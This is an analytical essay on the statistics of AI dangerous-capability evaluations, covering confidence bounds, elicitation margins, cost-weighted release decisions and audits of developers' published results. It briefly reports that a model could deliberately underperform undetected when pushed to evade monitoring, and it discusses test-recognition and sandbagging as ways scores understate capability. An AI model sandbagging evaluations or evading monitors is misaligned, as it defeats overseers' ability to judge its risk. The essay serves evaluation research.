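An evaluator can wrongly clear a model that has reached the threshold or fail to clear one that hasn't. Comparing the raw score with the threshold carries a high risk of the first error for borderline models. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) analyses this rule in manufacturing, where "capability" means how well a process keeps its products within specification. When the true capability equals the threshold, the chance of approval approaches one half. Capability values close to the threshold were common in a data set of 880 measured product dimensions.

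Requiring the upper bound to be below 45% lowers that chance to 5%, but only if the standard error is right. The next table shows how often each calculation would lead to each error, assuming normally distributed scores. The error rates are based on each design's full standard error, even where the evaluator used a smaller one to set her bound.

| Calculation | Clears a model that really averages 45% | Fails to clear a model that really averages 30% |
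|---|---|---|
| 200 runs, treating runs as independent | 31% | 18% |
| The same 200 runs, clustered by task | 19% | 30% |
| The same 200 runs, including every facet | 5% | 59% |
| 480 runs, including every facet | 5% | 28% |

The evaluator in the first row believes she has a 5% risk of missing a model at the threshold, but her real risk is 31%. Using the correct standard error with the same data protects the public but holds back most models that average 30%. Developers have their own reason to pay for testing with more scaffolds, because a more precise test is less likely to lead to safeguards on a harmless model.

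Getting the same decision twice doesn't show that it was right. Lee and Harris distinguish classification consistency, the chance that a repeated test gives the same decision, from classification accuracy, the chance that the decision matches the true score. If a model is tested twice using a scaffold without a debugger, both tests may give the same wrong decision. Mellenbergh and van der Linden, in *The Internal and External Optimality of Decisions Based on Tests*, argue that Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, isn't suited to assessing the consistency of such decisions.

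The 95% standard is only a convention, and the right level of confidence depends on what each error costs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives the rule. Releasing the model is the better choice if

$$P(\text{dangerous})\times C_{\text{miss}}\le P(\text{safe})\times C_{\text{delay}}$$

where the two costs are those of releasing a dangerous model and of needlessly delaying a safe one. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a delay, the evaluator can accept a 5% probability of danger. If it costs 100 times as much, she can accept only about 1%.

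Suppose she considered every average score equally likely before the test. After the 480-run evaluation, the probability that the model averages 45% or more is 1.3%, or odds of about 1 to 77. Release is then justified if a miss is at most 77 times as bad as a delay. With one prompt and one scaffold, the probability is 7.9%, and release is justified only if a miss is at most about 12 times as bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, neither result justifies release. This agrees with the 99% upper bound for the 480-run design, which is above the threshold at 45.6%.

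The decision also depends on what she knew beforehand. If the model's predecessor had come close to the threshold, she might have expected the new one to average about 45%, give or take ten points. The same 480 runs would then leave a 3.2% probability of danger, and the acceptable cost ratio would fall to about 30.

Costs have an even greater effect on the evidence needed for rare events. The same paper considers a test that must distinguish a model that causes harm in 1% of trials from one that does so in 0.5%. With a cost ratio of 100 and even odds at the start, an evaluator needs 915 trials without any harm. If both rates are ten times lower, she needs 9,204.

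The rule treats every miss as equally serious, although releasing a model that averages 46% is presumably less serious than releasing one that averages 80%. An evaluator who can estimate how the harm grows with capability should weight each possible score by the harm expected at that score. Few evaluators can do this, so the ratio is usually a judgement. The developer shouldn't make that judgement alone, because it bears the losses from delay but only part of the harm from misuse.

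### Adding a margin for what the evaluation failed to elicit

So far, the bound concerns the model's average score over acceptable conditions. An attacker who looks for better conditions gains an additional amount, the elicitation gap. If g is the largest gap that the evaluator considers plausible for the specified user, the test becomes

$$\bar X+1.645\,\sigma(\Delta)+g<\lambda$$

The margin for the elicitation gap is a separate term because the attacker always does better than the measured score, and testing more prompts and scaffolds of average quality doesn't reduce that gap. Sampling error can raise or lower a score, and it shrinks as the evaluator tests more conditions. Combining the two as if both were random errors would let an overestimate in one offset an underestimate in the other.

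The upper bound from the 480-run design is 3.9 points below the threshold, so an evaluator can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if the best scaffold beats the average by less than that. In the best-of-many calculation, the best of ten scaffolds beat the average by 12 points. Adding 12 points to the upper bound gives 53%, which is above the threshold. The model would have needed a score of about 22% or lower for the evaluator to conclude that it was below the threshold.

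Measuring the average more precisely can't solve this. Even if she knew that the model averaged exactly 30%, an attacker who could pick the best of 50 scaffolds would score about 47%. A bound on the average limits the best attainable score only if there is also a limit on how far an attacker can exceed the average.

She can avoid some of the guesswork by calculating the upper bound for the best scaffold's score on held-out tasks. The spread between scaffolds is then no longer sampling error, and g has to cover only the improvements she didn't try. She needs many more tasks for this, though. If the best of her ten scaffolds scores 41%, only four points below the threshold, she would have to run more than 200 tasks to rule it out, even if she ignores prompts and sets g to zero.

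Some developers set an alert threshold below the capability level that concerns them, and one calls the gap a "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that developer as saying it may adjust the alert threshold if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. The assessment also finds no justification for assuming that the developer's elicitation matches what attackers could do. If a buffer is meant to cover progress until the next test, the same margin can't also cover any shortfall in elicitation on the current test.

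### Whether precision can rescue a poor test

These calculations may concern the wrong quantity. A capability threshold usually describes a real-world effect, such as enabling a novice to build a weapon, whereas a score describes performance on a set of tasks. If the tasks don't represent the danger, a narrow interval around the score gives false confidence.

Krishna and colleagues report on Amazon's biology evaluation of Nova Premier, in which outside specialists gave the model 120 prompts and it answered 78 directly. Three experts scored the answers, which averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The specialists concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold. A thousand more prompts would have made the average accuracy score more precise, but they would not have shown whether someone could act on the answers.

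*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* states the objection mathematically. If a model is dangerous only on a kind of task that almost never appears in the test but makes up most real attacks, the test can return no harmful results while the real rate is close to 100%. For example, if all 40 hacking tasks involve websites, their results set no upper limit on the model's ability to attack a power station's control system unless the evaluator has reason to think the two skills go together.

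One partial remedy is a positive control, a reference model that other evidence shows to have the dangerous capability. If the reference model also scores 30%, the test doesn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If instead a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. According to the paper, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

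The threshold may also be uncertain. In educational testing, experts often set a pass mark by judging how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (1980) used generalizability theory to measure how much pass marks vary under two versions of this method. Experts could set a capability threshold by judging how a barely dangerous model would do on each hacking task. If the thresholds set by different panels had a standard deviation of four points, the two-scaffold design would not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, even with the normal factor, but the 480-run design still would.

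Precision is necessary but, as the objection shows, not sufficient. Kane, whom Brennan quotes, treats checking whether the errors are small enough for the decision as an integral part of judging validity. An error of an ounce doesn't matter on a bathroom scale, but it would make a scale useless for weighing tissue samples.

Attacking AISI's simulated company networks is much closer to a real attack than solving a set of short challenges. On the harder of the two networks, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the same 30% as in the invented example. The one-sided 95% upper bound for its success rate is 61%, which accounts only for chance variation between runs on that network. If the threshold were a 45% success rate on such networks, this realistic test couldn't show that the model was below it.

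Realistic tasks also take longer to build and run, so the same budget covers fewer of them and the score is less precise. Suppose the evaluator replaced her 40 hacking exercises with ten realistic attacks, kept the three prompts and four scaffolds, and found the same variance components. At a score of 30%, the upper bound would rise from 41.1% to 48.3%.

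## What published frameworks and system cards let a reader conclude

To repeat these calculations for a real model, an outsider needs a threshold, a standard error and a margin for any capability the evaluation failed to elicit. The threshold might be in the developer's safety framework, which describes the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The standard error and the margin might be in the system card, which the developer releases with a new model to describe its tests.

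### Thresholds in words

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that most frameworks describe capability thresholds and compare them with evaluation results. The descriptions can be hard to turn into a number. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

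Suppose a model breaks into 6 of 40 hardened systems. Whether it crosses the threshold depends on whether "many" means five systems or half of them, and a standard error can't resolve that ambiguity.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the levels, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is correct, but a lower bound of 30% is compatible with a best attainable score of 35% or 90%, so a reader still needs an estimate of the elicitation gap. OpenAI (May 2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach and published a second document relating its practices to European and Californian law.

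Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, used alert thresholds to flag models so that the company could respond. Version 3.1, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a set of levels called TCLs alongside the critical capability levels (CCLs). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the TCLs but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

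Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company first promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on regular risk reports, with rules for redactions and external review, and puts the old safety levels in an appendix.

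Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research, so a reader comparing two of the company's decisions has to check that the threshold stayed the same. The report expresses much of its uncertainty in words, such as the claim in its misalignment section that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. If "unlikely" means 20%, releasing the model is justified only if a miss is at most four times as bad as a delay, whereas at 2% a miss can be up to 49 times as bad.

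The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the margin in the previous section's formula. It requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. They have to consider possible under-elicitation in the evaluations and improvements in capability after the assessment, but they choose the size of the margin.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The assessment also found no justification for assuming that one developer's elicitation matches an attacker's. The scores apply to written policies, and several companies have since revised theirs, so a low score doesn't show that a company tests its current models badly.

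### Recent decisions

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

A margin of error matters more when a developer decides that a model is below a threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was below its "Critical" threshold because, in its tests, the models couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. In November it placed GPT-6.2 Sol below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although GPT-6.2 Astra reached it (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds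 for chemical and biological weapons.

The table puts some of the published evidence next to the developers' decisions. It draws on Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*; noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of that model's benchmark scores; SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026); Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026); and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

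| Test | Size | Result | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real systems | 226 challenges | GPT-6 Astra solved 86, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 | Astra Critical for hacking, Sol below |
| SRE-Bench, working out what a program does without its source code | Up to four attempts per task | GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four | Critical for hacking |
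| Virology Capabilities Test | At least ten repeats | GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, with refusals left out | High for biology |
| Bacteriophage exercise | 16 participants | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 |
| Bio-Probe, predicting experimental results | 21 results from seven academics | Probability forecasts | Exploratory test |

A reader can't put these scores on one scale because they are calculated differently. SRE-Bench has both a single-attempt and a best-of-four figure, the virology score is an average, and the feasibility result is the maximum over all the reports.

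Readers also need to know which results counted towards a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps by grouping its biology tests into those for the High threshold, those for the Critical threshold and "additional informational assessments". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its October 2026 model, has separate sections on elicitation for hacking and for harmful manipulation. Its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

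OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This was an adversarial test, and OpenAI doesn't report that Astra held back in its capability evaluations. If a model did hold back whenever it recognised a test, all its runs would score too low, and the variance between them wouldn't reveal the problem.

Bio-Probe shows how the number of items can make a score look more precise than it is. Its 21 results came from seven academics, about three each, and one academic's experiments are likely to resemble each other. If a model were right about half of the results, the standard error would be 11 percentage points if they were all independent, but 13 points with a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same academic. The academics hadn't published the results, however, so the model is unlikely to have seen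 the answers in training.

### The evidence that kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2

Anthropic asked people with relevant expertise to work on open-ended problems with Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

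All of these figures are evidence that the model is capable. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

How much a maximum score of 3 shows depends on how many teams tried. If all 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario had worked alone and each had submitted one report, up to 17% of similar participants might still have scored higher, at 95% confidence. They worked in teams, so there were fewer independent reports and the upper limit is above 17%. Feasibility scores also vary with the graders, and two scenarios are too few to show much about how scores vary between scenarios.

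The scaffold may have lowered the scores too. Anthropic wrote that the teams had significant operational problems caused by particular products and tools, and not necessarily by the model. An attacker with better tools would avoid some of these problems. To estimate how much the tools lowered the scores, Anthropic could have several teams repeat one scenario with a different set of tools.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complains that the company hasn't made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, a reader can calculate an interval but has nothing to compare it with. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for automating AI research, and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If that threshold were a factor of two, the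 true speedup could be above or below it and still fit the estimate.

### Variants of one model

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The versions shared a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) but had different safeguards, and one had no biological safeguards. SecureBio's report is useful for a variance analysis because it covers more than one safeguard configuration, a source of variation that often stays hidden.

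On the Virology Capabilities Test, the four variants scored between about 59% and 62%, so changing the safeguards on a single model moved its score by about three points. The first variant led GPT-6 Astra by about the same amount, and a reader who saw only one score for each model might take that lead as progress. All the scores are far above the experts' 21.6%, so a three-point difference wouldn't affect a decision based on that baseline.

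The scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer. That is reasonable if the specified user can get past the refusals. But if the model refuses mostly the hardest questions, the average over the rest is too high. The variant without safeguards can be used to check for this, because it should answer nearly everything.

Safeguards had a much larger effect on another test, in which an agent tries to get a dangerous order past DNA manufacturers' screening. With the separate biological filter switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Both variants were GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio received them less than two weeks apart, so a reader can't tell from the model's name alone which variant a score describes.

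Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says that the company releases one model under two names, and that the Fable configuration has extra safeguards against some risky tasks in biology and hacking. So a capability score for Fable alone could understate what the model can do.

### What one extra figure reveals

The SRE-Bench results include the success rate within four attempts, which helps an outsider learn more about how much scores vary between runs. Let f be the chance that GPT-6 Astra fails a given task on one attempt. It solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so if attempts are independent, the average of f is 0.12 and the average of f⁴ is 0.008. The variance between runs is the average of f(1 − f), which depends on how the failures are spread over tasks.

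There are two extreme cases that fit both figures.

| | Tasks | Chance of failure | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures concentrated | 30% of tasks | 41% | 0.071 |
| | The other 70% | 0 | |
| Failures spread out | 0.8% of tasks | 100% | 0.100 |
| | The other 99.2% | 11% | |

The total variance is 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.106. Chance between runs therefore accounts for 68% to 94% of it, and differences between tasks account for the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, the same calculation puts the share due to chance at 19% to 42%. An evaluator who used Sol's variance components to plan a test of Astra would badly underestimate that share. Neither model's figures cover other prompts or scaffolds.

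### An audit of FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber results can support a fuller audit. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15.0%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38.1%). OpenAI judged Sol to be below the Critical threshold and Astra to have reached it. OpenAI said it cleared Sol because the end-to-end attacks failed, so the question for the audit is whether the FrontierCyber score alone could have supported that decision.

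A reader can use the total passes and failures to calculate the combined variance from everything that differs between challenges. For Sol this is 0.150 × 0.850, or 0.128. It includes task difficulty, interactions between tasks and the other conditions, and chance between runs. The totals aren't enough to separate these sources, but the standard error doesn't require separating them, because adding challenges would reduce the error from all of them. Dividing the variance by the 226 challenges and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, if the challenges are a fair sample of a larger set and don't share flaws.

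The components for prompt, scaffold and their interaction are hidden, because they would move Sol's whole score up or down.

FrontierCyber has no pass mark for Critical, but the audit can use Astra as a positive control instead. If OpenAI was right about Astra, a model that scores 38.1% on these challenges is dangerous enough to be Critical, so the pass mark should be 38.1% or lower. Counting only the visible error, the upper bound for Sol is 15.0 + 1.645 × 2.4, or about 19%, which is well below Astra's score.

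How large the hidden components must be to change this depends on the claim.

| Claim about Sol | Hidden standard deviation that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Its average over acceptable prompts and scaffolds is below 38.1% | 13.8 points |
| An attacker with the best of ten scaffolds would stay below 38.1% | 7.0 points |
| The same attacker would stay below 25% | 2.7 points |

The second and third rows add the gain from choosing the best of ten scaffolds, 1.54 standard deviations, to the upper bound. This assumes that all the hidden variance is between scaffolds.

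For comparison, the five scaffolds that Alias Robotics ran on Cybench gave scores that averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, part of which is chance variation. At scores around 15%, the same spread in log-odds would give a standard deviation of about six points. So the claim about Sol's average seems to hold. The claim about an attacker who can choose a scaffold holds only narrowly if the Critical threshold is at Astra's score, and fails if the threshold is 25%. If Irregular had already found an unusually good scaffold, the attacker would gain less by choosing another, and the case for clearing Sol would be stronger.

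The results support the conclusion that Astra is better than Sol at these challenges much more strongly than they support either claim about a threshold. If both models used the same scaffold, its main effect cancels out of the comparison. Astra leads by 23 points, and the visible errors of the two scores combine to a standard error of about four. The lead would be in doubt only if the fit between each model and the scaffold varied with a standard deviation of at least about 9.5 points.

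OpenAI cleared GPT-5.6 because the model couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets. This reason deserves more weight because such attacks are close to the definition of Critical. A reader would need the number of targets and attempts to check it. After 20 failed attempts on one target, a success rate of up to 14% on that target would still be plausible with the same scaffold and budget.

### Developers' reasons for publishing less

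Money and time limit testing, especially with human participants. Recruiting another 16 experts is expensive, and outside testers often have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent its preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. Expense is a weaker reason to limit automated hacking tests. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid, 40 challenges with four scaffolds and two runs each would cost $3,200, plus the work of building the scaffolds. OpenAI already spends heavily on other safety measures. It monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misaligned behaviour and acknowledges that the computing cost is significant.

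Once a developer has its results, publishing the number of runs, the token limit and the individual passes and failures costs almost nothing, so cost doesn't explain why it would withhold them.

Security is a better reason for keeping tasks secret. A description of an unsolved weakness or a step in making a pathogen could help an attacker, and public tasks can end up in the training data of later models. But a variance analysis needs only codes such as "task 17" and "scaffold B" next to each result. Even coded results might reveal something sensitive, such as that one scaffold is far better than the rest. In that case, the developer could publish only the variance components and let an external reviewer check the full table. Anthropic's policy already provides for redactions and external review.

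Developers also rely on expert judgement and several kinds of evidence. This answers part of the criticism, because experts can notice that a model almost succeeded or failed for a trivial reason, which a pass rate can't show. Using several tests with different tasks also protects against one bad set of tasks. But experts' judgements vary too, so if two of three experts who see the same evidence think the model is below the threshold, a reader should also be told what the third expert thinks.

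Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence if they all use the developer's scaffold. Tests by an outside team with its own methods are more informative. SecureBio kept control of its methodology, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. Outside testers who follow a developer's suggestions may miss the same techniques the developer missed.

For its safeguard tests, OpenAI already publishes some of the information readers need. The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% intervals for one set of attempts to make the model assist with harmful requests. For another set, it plots how often the model resists all n attacks as n increases. A similar curve of how often hacking attempts succeed would show how much an attacker gains by trying again.

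Nineteen days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A developer can misconfigure a hacking test too, and readers can find the mistake only if the developer describes the configuration.

### What a report has to disclose

For an outsider to repeat the calculation, a report needs to include the following.

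- **The claim and the line.** It names the user, their budget and access, and the score that would have crossed the threshold. If the threshold has no score, it explains what evidence would have changed the decision.
- **One row for every run.** Each row has a code for the task, prompt and scaffold, the exact model version and safeguard settings, the token limit and the result. Refusals and software faults have their own codes, so that readers can decide how to count them.
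- **The scoring rule.** It states whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts, and whether the model learned that an answer was right. If people or AI models graded the answers, each grader's marks appear separately.
- **How the evaluators chose the conditions.** This includes where the tasks came from, which scaffolds they tried and rejected, and whether they chose the best one on the same tasks that they used for the final score.
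- **The margin for elicitation.** It gives the number of points, the reasons for that number, and how the best score on held-out tasks was changing when the team stopped.
- **The decision rule.** It gives the confidence level and the date on which the developer fixed it, along with any other evidence or expert disagreement that affected the outcome.

The 480-run design from earlier would fill a table of 480 rows, with about eight columns.
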